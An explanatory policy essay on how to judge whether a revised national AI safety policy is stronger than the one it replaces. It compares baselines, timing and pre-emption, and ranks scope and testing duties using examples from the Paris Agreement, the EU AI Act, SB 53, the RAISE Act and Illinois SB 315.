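# How to judge whether a national AI safety policy is stronger than the one it replaces

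## What national AI safety policies contain and why their direction of change needs a test

A national AI safety policy is a set of rules by which a government tries to keep the most capable AI models from causing serious harm. It typically specifies which developers it covers, requires them to take steps such as testing models for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents, and gives an authority some way to enforce the rules. Governments often move thresholds, postpone dates, and replace one order with another, which can make it hard to tell whether the policy as a whole has become stricter or looser.

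Uncertainty about whether a new policy is stronger than the old one is tolerable at home, but it matters more once a government has promised other governments that its policy will only get stronger. Some proposals for AI agreements borrow a design called pledge-and-review, under which each state sets its own commitments, reports on how it is carrying them out and submits the reports to review. A state can therefore pledge little and, the next time, pledge less. A progression rule addresses the second problem by requiring each new commitment to be stronger than the one before it, so someone has to decide whether it is.

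### What the Paris Agreement requires

The design is best known from climate policy. The parties to the UN's framework convention on climate change (UNFCCC) adopted the *Paris Agreement* in December 2015. Under the agreement, each party writes a "nationally determined contribution", its plan for limiting greenhouse gas emissions, and submits a new one every five years. The secretariat keeps the plans in a public registry. Parties report their emissions and progress, technical experts review the reports, and every five years the parties together assess their progress towards the treaty's goals. The treaty makes its compliance committee "non-adversarial and non-punitive", so any pressure has to come from publicity and from other states.

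Under the earlier Kyoto Protocol, members negotiated binding targets together. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* suggests that Kyoto's strictness probably kept out some large polluters, including the United States, and that letting each country set its own targets brought wider participation. The Paris negotiators replaced common targets with the progression rule.

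Under Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement, each party's next contribution "will represent a progression beyond the Party's then current nationally determined contribution" and will "reflect its highest possible ambition", in the light of its capabilities and circumstances. The first standard compares a plan with its predecessor, and the second compares it with the most the party could do. Article 4.3 gives no unit of measurement for either, so it doesn't settle whether a party has progressed if it promises a larger share of renewable electricity but a looser limit on emissions.

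According to *Self-defined progression and the limits of the Paris ratchet*, Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement leaves the metric, the baseline and the accounting conventions to each party. India's plan for 2035 satisfies the article's wording because it raises all three numerical targets in its plan for 2030. But if the economy grows at the same rate under both plans (the calculation used rates from 5 to 8 per cent a year), the new plan lets emissions rise faster each year between 2030 and 2035 than the old one did between 2020 and 2030. This is because the new plan halves the required rate of decline in emissions intensity (emissions per unit of economic output).

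Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an economy grows by 6 per cent a year. If its emissions intensity must fall by 4 per cent a year, total emissions rise by about 1.8 per cent a year. If the required fall is then reduced to 2 per cent a year, emissions rise by about 3.9 per cent a year. The intensity target for the later year is still lower than the target for the earlier one, so the pledge appears to have improved.

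Voigt, Sauter and colleagues (2025) argue that parties do not have full discretion over their level of ambition, because "highest possible ambition" is a normative requirement of its own. They describe the opposite view as a common belief. They may well be right about the law, but the difficulty in the Indian case would remain, because a reviewer cannot use a duty to aim high to determine which of two plans aims higher.

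A progression rule also applies only when a state submits a new pledge, so a test for "stronger" does nothing about states that submit no plan or leave the agreement. By September 2025, only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted the plans due that February, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The United States has twice given notice that it would leave.

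### Which AI agreements would need such a test

Only agreements in which countries set their own commitments need a test of whether a new national policy is stronger than the one it replaces. The Harvard International Review article proposes an agreement of this kind, as does *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* in Pearls and Irritations. The second article recommends voluntary commitments, mutual pressure and regular updates, and would add verification informed by experience with non-proliferation.

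Most of the detailed treaty proposals instead set one limit for every state. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate models above a set amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The suggested limits differ by a factor of ten thousand, from 10^21 FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) through 10^23 (Bilge) and 10^24 (Trager and colleagues) to 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI). *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, written to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require states to report those between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance. A central agency, not the individual state, could change these limits. Under such a treaty,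 a reviewer checks whether a state complies with the common limit and has little need to compare its policy with last year's.

A progression rule for AI seems to have been proposed but not adopted in any agreement now in operation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a UN dialogue that seated all 193 member states, nine G7 declarations, a nonbinding American-led declaration on supply chains and an agreement among 29 countries to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, but it mentions no duty on any state to make its next AI policy stronger than its last. The survey covers one season of meetings rather than all treaties, so a full check would have to include the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024), which Scholefield and colleagues list among existing initiatives.

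### The four dimensions in one policy

A policy can change in several ways at once, so a comparison has to consider each one separately. Scope, trigger, testing duties and enforcement powers cover most of what matters. The EU AI Act of 2024 contains all four in its rules for general-purpose models, which underlie chatbots and many other products. (The EU is not a nation, but an AI agreement could admit regional organisations of states as parties, as the Paris Agreement does.) The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the trigger and fines described here come from the amended text.

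A policy's scope determines who its rules can cover. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the duties fall on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are established. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A later version of the policy could widen or narrow its scope by changing any of these criteria.

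The trigger is the condition that brings a model or developer under a duty. The Act's heavier duties are triggered by "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes a model has the relevant high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model lacks those capabilities despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. It must amend the threshold when technical progress requires. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the present figure as under review.

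Once a model meets the trigger, *Article 55* of the Act requires the provider to evaluate it with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity. The provider carries out the evaluation, so a revised law that brought in an outside evaluator would be stronger on testing duties even if the trigger stayed the same.

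Enforcement powers are what the authority can do to a provider that fails in these duties. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a provider that withholds documents or refuses access to a model. Enforcement needs its own ranking because duties can apply before the authority can fine providers for breaching them. The duties on providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission set 2 August 2026 as the day from which it would enforce them with fines, so providers of new models had the duties for a year without that penalty.

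### Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications, and training compute is the total number of these operations, not the speed at which they are performed. Nvidia's H100, a chip made for AI work, performs 990 trillion operations a second, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. At that speed, a single H100 would take about 320 years to perform 10^25 operations (FLOP). Ten thousand would take about twelve days, though somewhat longer in practice because large clusters don't run at full speed.

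Regulators like to use training compute as a measure because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because computing hardware is physical, countable and made by few suppliers. A developer can also estimate the figure before training begins, whereas a model's abilities are hard to predict. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers treat a compute threshold as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer scrutiny. They also report disagreement over whether to count only the main training run or later refinement as well. Two policies with the same numerical threshold may therefore cover different models.

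Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields, rises as researchers find better methods. Suppose a model that can find serious flaws in software takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train this year, so the EU's presumption applies to it. If better methods then cut the compute needed to a quarter, another developer could train an equally able model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is half the threshold, so the presumption would not apply to the new model, even though the law had not changed. The Commission could still designate the new model, but would have to notice it first.

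In this example, a government that lowered its threshold from 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^24 would only keep its policy as strong as before. The EU's duty to amend its thresholds shows that lawmakers anticipated this problem. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, Miotti and Wasil want states to revisit the number at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler suggest every couple of months. The direction in which a number moved does not by itself show whether the policy grew stronger, which complicates a progression rule.

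### Stronger, better and sufficient

People who argue about a changed policy often confuse whether it is stronger, whether it is better and whether it is sufficient. A policy is *stronger* than its predecessor if it places more models or developers under duties, makes those duties more demanding, or backs them with greater powers. It is *better* if the change was wise, taking all its drawbacks and errors into account. It is *sufficient* if it achieves its purpose, for instance by keeping the danger at a level people can accept.

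A stronger rule can be a mistake. Scholefield and colleagues note that many people consider AI model testing an immature science, in which rewording a prompt can change the results considerably. A law that doubled the number of compulsory tests would be stronger on testing duties but might waste scarce staff time on scores that mean little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a very strict plan and concedes that it would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. It argues that these drawbacks are justified because the alternative is far more dangerous. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller can agree that the plan is very strong and still reject it.

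Weakening a rule can also be sensible. If the EU had first treated everyone who fine-tunes a model as a full provider and later adopted the one-third line, the change would have been a regression, a change that lowers the protection a policy gives. It would still have been a good decision if most fine-tuning adds little danger.

Sufficiency is a further question, which the Paris Agreement handles separately from progress. Article 4.3 concerns each party's own plan, while the five-yearly stocktake under Article 14 concerns what all the plans achieve together. Voigt and colleagues observe that current national plans fall short of limiting warming to 1.5°C, however much each may improve on the last. Similarly, a country that went from no AI law to a bare reporting duty would have made progress but would still fall far short of the standards in the draft treaty on superintelligence.

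A progression rule, like the method that follows, concerns only whether a new policy is stronger than the one it replaces, not whether it is better. A government that has cut back its policy will usually call the cut an improvement, so the rule could never bind anyone if "better" counted as "stronger".

### The order of the steps

The reviewer first chooses the two policies to compare. The more important choice is the baseline, the earlier policy, which the reviewer identifies by version and date. The reviewer then ranks the two policies separately on scope, testing duties, enforcement powers and triggers. Triggers take longer to rank. Compute thresholds need separate treatment because rising efficiency changes what they cover, and triggers based on capability, revenue or official designation present other difficulties. The reviewer combines the four rankings into one verdict, and only then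 considers whether the state had a good reason for any reduction. Because reviewers can disagree at every step, a panel of experts should reach the verdict under set rules. Two complete comparisons then illustrate the procedure, one of EU policy from 2024 to 2026 and one of US policy from 2023 to 2026.

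## Choosing the two policies to compare

A reviewer first has to decide which earlier policy to use as the baseline, whether to judge both policies as enacted, as applied or as enforced, how much of the country's law to count, and which date's facts to use. Any of these choices can change which policy looks stronger. A government that makes them after writing its new policy can often choose a comparison that favors it.

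### Which earlier policy

Suppose a country has had three AI safety policies, and the third is stronger than the second but weaker than the first. Whether the third counts as progress depends on which of the earlier two it is compared with.

The third policy is progress when compared with its immediate predecessor. The predecessor's text is on record, and comparing against it isolates the latest decision, which is the one the present government can fairly answer for. Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement uses this baseline. The drawback is that a deep cut makes later progress easy to report. After falling to 1, the country could make three small rises and report progress each time without getting back to 3.

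The third policy is a regression when compared with the strongest policy the country has had. With this baseline, a government gains nothing by weakening its policy and then strengthening it again. But the baseline also holds every later government to the most ambitious pledge, which gives cautious governments a reason to pledge little. The reviewer must also rank all the earlier policies, and there may be no single strongest one if one had a wider scope and another had heavier fines.

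The first pledge is a fixed baseline, so it is useful for measuring total change. But it becomes too easy to beat once a country has gone well past it. If three successive pledges had strengths of 1, 3 and 2, a reviewer comparing the third with the first would record the cut from 3 to 2 as progress.

A reviewer could instead compare the new law with what would have happened without it, which matters when the old law has an end date. If a law of strength 3 is due to expire in December and parliament replaces it with one of strength 2, the country has a weaker law than before but more than it would have had if parliament had done nothing. But nobody can check what would have happened, so a government could claim that it would otherwise have repealed everything, and then any law would count as progress.

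| Baseline | Verdict on the last policy if strengths run 3, 1, 2 | Verdict if strengths run 1, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate predecessor | Progress | Regression |
| Strongest policy ever held | Regression | Regression |
| First pledge | Regression | Progress |
| No change (the second policy would have continued) | Progress | Regression |

Some trade agreements contain a rule of this kind, known as a ratchet. CETA, the agreement between the EU and Canada, lets each side keep certain existing measures that break its investment rules. Under the clause in Lewik's *Article 8.15 Reservations and exceptions CETA*, an amendment to such a measure is exempt only to the extent that it doesn't make the measure conform less than it did "immediately before the amendment". Suppose a country lists a 30 per cent cap on foreign ownership, raises it to 49 per cent and later wants to lower it to 40. The 40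 per cent cap would fail the test because it is stricter than the 49 per cent cap it replaces, even though it is more open than the original 30 per cent cap.

NAFTA, the former North American trade agreement, had a similar test for existing tax measures. An amendment could not decrease a measure's conformity "at the time of the amendment" (World Trade Institute, *North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA)*, 1992). The CPTPP, a trade agreement mostly among Pacific countries, also has separate articles on non-conforming measures in its investment and services chapters.

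While a ratchet holds, the immediate predecessor is also the strongest version so far, because no version has been weaker than the one before it. The two baselines differ only after a cut that nobody challenged or that the other parties excused. A test against the immediate predecessor then uses the reduced measure, so a country that had slipped from 49 to 20 per cent could move to 30 and pass. These trade clauses also let a country stand still, since they forbid only a decrease, whereas a progression rule like the Paris Agreement's requires each step to go beyond the last.

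Under an AI agreement, it would probably be best to judge a new policy against the one it immediately replaced, and to note beside that verdict how the new policy compares with the strongest earlier one. In the first example, the entry would read "progress since the second policy, still below the first".

### Enacted, applied or enforced

A legislature enacts a law, the duties in it usually start to apply some time later, and an authority then enforces them or fails to. A reviewer could compare policies at any of these stages.

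The enacted text is public and dated, but a state could claim immediate credit for strict duties that start in ten years. The duties that already apply show what developers must do today, but a reviewer who counts only those would miss the cancellation of a duty that was about to start. Enforcement best reflects the protection people get, though it is the hardest of the three to document and can change with a budget or a court case while the policy stays the same.

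A policy can be in effect but not enforceable against a particular company. Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which adds realistic intimate body parts to images, took effect on 1 August 2026 with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) reports that the AI company xAI asked a federal court to block enforcement, the court refused and xAI appealed. If the court had agreed, the ban's text and start date would have stayed the same, but Minnesota could not have enforced it against xAI. A reviewer should record such an order as a fact about enforcement, not as a new policy.

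A pending lawsuit against the old policy doesn't reduce the baseline. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". A reviewer checking that claim should compare the replacement with the whole 2024 Act.

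A bill that never became law can't be a predecessor under any of these readings. Utah's HB 286 would have required developers of very large models to publish safety plans and report incidents. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If Utah passes a milder bill next year, it won't take away any protection that people there already had.

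A bill that a governor or president vetoes doesn't change the baseline either. If it did, a legislature could raise the baseline with a bill that never bound anyone, and the first modest law after a veto would count as a regression. In Connecticut, a technology trade group asked the governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI law, but he signed it. Had he vetoed it, the baseline would have remained whatever law Connecticut had before. A vetoed bill may still be good evidence that a state could have aimed higher, which is the other standard in Article 4.3.

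### Delays and exemptions for existing products

Governments sometimes postpone a duty before it has started to apply, as the EU did in 2026 with its duties for high-risk AI systems. Utah moved the start of its Digital Choice Act, which lets social media users take their data to rival services, to 1 July 2027. A reviewer who counts only duties that already apply will find no change, because the postponed duty did not yet bind anyone, while one who reads the enacted text will find a cut, because protection will start later than the law originally provided.

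Comparing the two timetables supports the second reading. Suppose a testing duty was to start in January 2027 and parliament moves it to January 2029. The old and new laws differ only between those dates, when only the old law requires tests. The old law is therefore stronger for two years and equally strong the rest of the time, so the delay is a temporary regression. Under the "no change" reading, a government could postpone the same duty every two years indefinitely without a reviewer recording a single cut. A duty may be unworkable until technical standards exist, and that may be a good reason to delay it, but the new timetable is still weaker than the old one.

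If a law that delays a testing requirement also exempts products already on the market, some of those products will never have to be tested. Suppose a developer releases two models a year. Under the old timetable, it would have to test the four models it releases in 2027 and 2028. Under the new one, the requirement starts in 2029, when those models are already on the market and therefore exempt. Without the exemption, the developer would still have to test them, but later.

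A policy can exempt models already deployed without using the word "exempt" if its duties apply only at release. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, according to its sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). On that wording, a developer that deployed a model before the duty began would not have to publish a report until it substantially modified or replaced the model.

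How much protection a country loses this way depends on how long the exempt models stay in use. A company can retire a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one it has published for anyone to download. The reviewer should therefore list the exempt models and say when, if ever, each exemption ends.

### One statute or the whole body of law

Comparing one statute with its replacement keeps the work manageable, but it can miss that the government weakened another statute while strengthening that one. Counting all laws, official guidance and voluntary codes avoids this problem but takes much longer. Voluntary codes need a separate entry because a company can abandon one without breaking the law. In mid-2026 President Trump signed an order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier AI (the most capable models), as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. If a country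 replaced a compulsory test with a voluntary review like this, anyone who gave both the same weight would wrongly find no change.

The choice matters most in federal countries. In the United States, Congress can pre-empt state law, meaning that a federal statute displaces state rules on the same subject. Suppose one state has AI rules of strength 3, the other states have none, and Congress enacts a national rule of strength 2. If the federal rule is a ceiling, every state ends up at 2. Federal law is then stronger than before, and so are the rules in most states, but the rules in the strictest state are weaker. If the federal rule is a floor, states keep any stronger rules of their own, so the strictest state stays at 3 and the others rise to 2.

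Counting the states that gain can mislead, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If the developer follows the strictest state's rules everywhere, people in the other states already benefit from them. A ceiling of 2 could then lower protection across the country, even though 49 states had no law of their own.

By 2 December 2026 Congress had not enacted a general override of state AI laws, though there had been several attempts to override them. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts these attempts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, an executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous".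 A new Super Intelligence Task Force has since taken over that task force's work, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already displaces conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law.

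In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that its wording could displace three state laws on frontier developers. The narrower FRONTIER Act followed in July and was pending in a House committee when LegiScan recorded its status (*US HB9925*, 2026).

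*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would ordinarily last at most 45 days, and a final order at most 90, renewable on a new finding. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day. But the same section would make these orders the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A reviewer who looked only at the new power would miss that the Act also closes any other legal route.

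Section 9(b) of the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors, rules for government purchasing and rules for those who deploy or use AI. The bill doesn't define "new". If the word covers only obligations that states add later, existing state laws stay in force and the bill mostly adds protection. The sponsors' summary suggests that the clause also covers existing laws, since it lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets.

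Supporters and critics of the bill have partly been making different comparisons, so both can be right. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called it "the strongest federal proposal to date", which compares it only with other federal proposals. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, also preferred it to the earlier draft in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, but objected that it would displace state safeguards.

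On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal rule a floor, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, when any unfinished bill has to start again.

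*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a 1 December debate in which the head of a technology trade group argued that differing state rules burden companies, especially small ones. EPIC's director wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. A uniform rule may well be cheaper to follow, which could make it better but not stronger. A federal floor would require someone to decide which state laws are "more protective", the same judgement that a progression rule calls for.

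For a progression rule, it makes sense to compare all binding national law, plus any state or regional law that the new national policy displaces. Otherwise a government could report a new national rule as a gain without counting the protections it removed. Other state law is left out so that a national government isn't held responsible when a state legislature chooses to weaken its own law, as Colorado's did.

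### Which date for the facts

A policy's reach depends on outside conditions as well as on its text. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the preceding 36 months. That period moves forward on the first day of each month, so more developers could come under these duties without any change to the law.

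Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 2024 law covers developers with revenue above $5 billion, and that two qualified when it passed. In 2026 the government raises the threshold to $8 billion. Three developers exceed the new threshold that year, but five exceed the old one, so the change reduces coverage from five developers to three. Comparing the 2026 count with the 2024 count would make the change look like an increase from two to three.

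The reviewer should apply both policies to the same list of models and developers on the same date. The natural date is the day the government adopts the new policy, because the government could have known the facts on that day and can't attribute the result to later events. If either policy has duties that start later, the reviewer should compare the policies again on a date after all those duties have begun, to tell a delay from a lasting cut.

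### A form for fixing the choices in advance

A state could settle these matters by filing a short form along with its current policy, before it starts drafting the next one, when it doesn't yet know which choices will favour it. If it later wants to change an entry, the reviewer can run the comparison with the original entry and again with the new one, and publish both results.

| Entry | What the state files |
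|---|---|
| Current policy | Title, version and date of adoption of each law; this becomes the next baseline |
| Strongest earlier policy | Title and date, for the second comparison; if there is no single strongest policy, each candidate |
| Timetable | The date on which each duty starts and the date from which the authority can impose penalties |
| Existing products | Which models are exempt because they are already on the market, and what ends the exemption |
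| Laws counted | All binding national laws and guidance, with voluntary codes on a separate list |
| State or regional laws | Laws on the same subjects that a national change could displace |
| Date for the facts | The day of adoption of the next policy, and a later day by which all duties in both policies will have started |
| Source of the facts | The register or data from which the reviewer will list models and developers |

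## Ranking scope, testing duties and enforcement powers

Once the baseline and dates are settled, the reviewer can rank the two policies on scope, testing duties and enforcement powers. An ordinal scale is enough because a progression rule depends only on which policy ranks higher. The levels are only ranks, so the reviewer can't add them together or treat a policy at level 3 as three times as strong as one at level 1.

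On every scale, the reviewer gives a policy credit for what it requires, but not for what it permits or encourages. For example, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, gets credit for requiring developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents, but not for the provision that "encourages" them to report incidents with smaller models.

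Many of the examples here come from SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A national comparison would usually leave out state laws, but these three share much of their wording, and New York's exists in two published versions. That makes it easy to see how one change affects a ranking.

### Scope

To compare two scopes, the reviewer lists every developer, model and use that each covers. The new scope is wider only if it covers everything the old one does and more. If each covers something the other leaves out, the reviewer cannot rank them.

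Counting the categories each policy covers can give the wrong answer. Suppose an old policy covers developers of commercial models and deployers, which are businesses that use someone else's model. A new policy covers developers of commercial models, of models used only inside the company that built them, and of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The count has risen from two to three, but a bank that uses a bought-in model to assess loans no longer has any duties.

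A public register could turn the list into levels. Level 1 would cover developers that offer a model through their own service. Level 2 would add open-weight models, level 3 would add models used only inside the company, and level 4 would add deployers. Level 5 would remove any exemptions for research, defence or small firms. A policy would reach a level only if it also covered everything on the levels below. Many policies skip a level, for instance by covering deployers but not internal use, and for those the reviewer has to go back to the list.

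A policy can also cover a model for one duty and not for another, so each duty needs its own list of the models it covers. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party, so a company that keeps a model to itself doesn't have to publish the report that the law requires at release. A large company must still send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. For the EU, a chart in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows that free open-source models are exempt from two documentation duties, but shows no exemption from model evaluation, incident reporting or cybersecurity. Ending the exemption would apply the documentation duties to more models without changing which models must be tested.

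South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to deployers as well as developers, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. People who merely use AI products have no duties, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. Some of the Act's rules concern "high-impact" AI. The translation published as CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* lists the assessment of schoolchildren among the high-impact areas, and ends the list with any other area of significant impact that a presidential decree adds. The government can therefore widen the scope without amending the Act, so the reviewer also has to read the decrees in force on the chosen date. A system can be both high-impact and "high-performance", with separate duties for each, according to the Stimson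 Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, so removing it from one category would leave it in the other.

Defence exemptions can be hard to rank because outsiders may not know how far they extend. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a reviewer would need to read those contracts to list the models this clause exempts. If California replaced the clause with a plain exemption for military models, a reviewer might have to leave the item unranked.

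New York's AI safety law expanded in some areas and narrowed in others. The legislature passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The governor signed it that December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) then replaced almost all of its text.

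| Item | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Models offered to others | Covered | Covered |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered in full, because "deploy" includes the developer's own use | Covered by the safety framework and by summaries to the state, but not by the report due at release |
| Smaller models distilled from a frontier model | Covered if the computing cost more than $5 million | Covered only if they pass the general compute threshold themselves |
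| Frontier developers too small to count as "large" | No duties | A basic report at release and incident reports |
| University research | Exempt at any accredited institution | Exempt at accredited institutions in New York State |
| Empire AI, a New York research consortium | No exemption by name | Exempt |

Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it gains similar abilities. A distilled model can be capable and still take little compute to train, so dropping distillation from the law is a real loss. But the amended Act also puts duties on some developers who previously had none, and a university outside New York can no longer rely on the research exemption. Neither scope contains the other, so they are not comparable by set inclusion. A reviewer who thinks distilled models matter most can explain why, but that is a separate argument about importance.

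### Testing duties

A law can require tests without specifying who carries them out, when, to what standard, or what happens if the model does badly, so each of these needs its own scale.

| Level | Who tests | When | To what standard | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has to | No time set | None | Nothing |
| 1 | The developer | After release | The developer's own | The developer reports or publishes it |
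| 2 | An outsider whom the developer chooses | Before release | A general legal standard, such as "state of the art" | The developer must reduce the risk |
| 3 | A government body, or an outsider whom it chooses | Before release and at intervals afterwards | A published protocol that any two testers would carry out in the same way | The developer can't release the model, or must withdraw it |

The reviewer assigns a level by working out the least a developer could do without breaking the law. A new testing duty is stronger than the old one if it ranks at least as high in every column and higher in at least one.

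SB 53 leaves most of the choices to developers. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it decides that a model is dangerous and what safeguards it then applies. By the time it releases a model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments that the framework called for, including their results. It must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to use any. One company could promise to hold back any model that crosses a danger threshold, another could promise only to review its safeguards, and both would comply. The state can penalise a company that breaks its own framework, but the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

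The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called a draft of SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Earlier proposals also included outside audits and a "kill switch", according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. SB 53 still counts as stronger than what it replaced, because a vetoed bill is never the baseline and California had no such law before.

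Article 55 of the EU AI Act also leaves testing to the developer, but it requires the tests to reflect the state of the art rather than a framework the developer writes. The developer must also document its adversarial tests. The evaluation clause gives no date, so a reviewer would have to look for one in the rest of the Act and the Commission's guidance before assigning a level for timing.

| Duty | Who tests | When | Standard | After a bad result |
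|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developer (1) | By release (2) | Its own framework (1) | Publishes a summary (1) |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer (1) | No date in the clause | State of the art (2) | Reduces the risk (2) |
| RAISE Act as passed | Developer (1) | Before deployment (2) | Its own protocol (1) | Can't deploy if the risk is unreasonable (3) |
| RAISE Act as amended | Developer (1) | By release (2) | Its own framework (1) | Publishes a summary (1) |

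New York's amendment reduced the Act's testing duties. As passed, the Act prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required records of tests and results detailed enough for a third party to repeat the procedure. The amendment removed both provisions. In return, the state gets regular summaries of risk assessments on internal use. That clause covers "any assessment" the developer has made, so it doesn't by itself require a new one each quarter.

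Ranking testing duties on a single scale would hide some difficult trade-offs. Suppose the old law requires the developer to test a model before release, and the new one requires an independent test six months after release. The new law is stronger on who tests, because an independent tester has less reason to overlook a problem, but weaker on when, because people may have been harmed by the time the tester reports.

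A reviewer can't rank the two testing duties from the policies alone, as an example with invented figures shows. Assume that the in-house test catches half of all dangerous models and the independent test catches 80 per cent. Assume also that a dangerous model nobody catches does harm at a steady rate for two years, and that the developer withdraws any model that fails. The in-house test then prevents 50 per cent of the harm. The independent test misses the first six months, so it prevents 80 per cent of the harm in the remaining 18 months, or 60 per cent of the total. But if the developer has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw them, and the independent test prevents none of the harm. The better arrangement depends on how developers release their models, so the reviewer should report that neither duty is stronger overall.

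The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, a duty that many people would put at the top of a single ranking. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

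The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and reports, but doesn't have to test the model. A developer with an undemanding framework could follow it fully and pass. If the auditor finds departures from the rules, it must describe them and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report, but the audit section doesn't require anyone to stop using the model. A scale that ran from self-testing up to independent checks would rank this audit above Article 55, even though only Article 55 requires someone to test the model.

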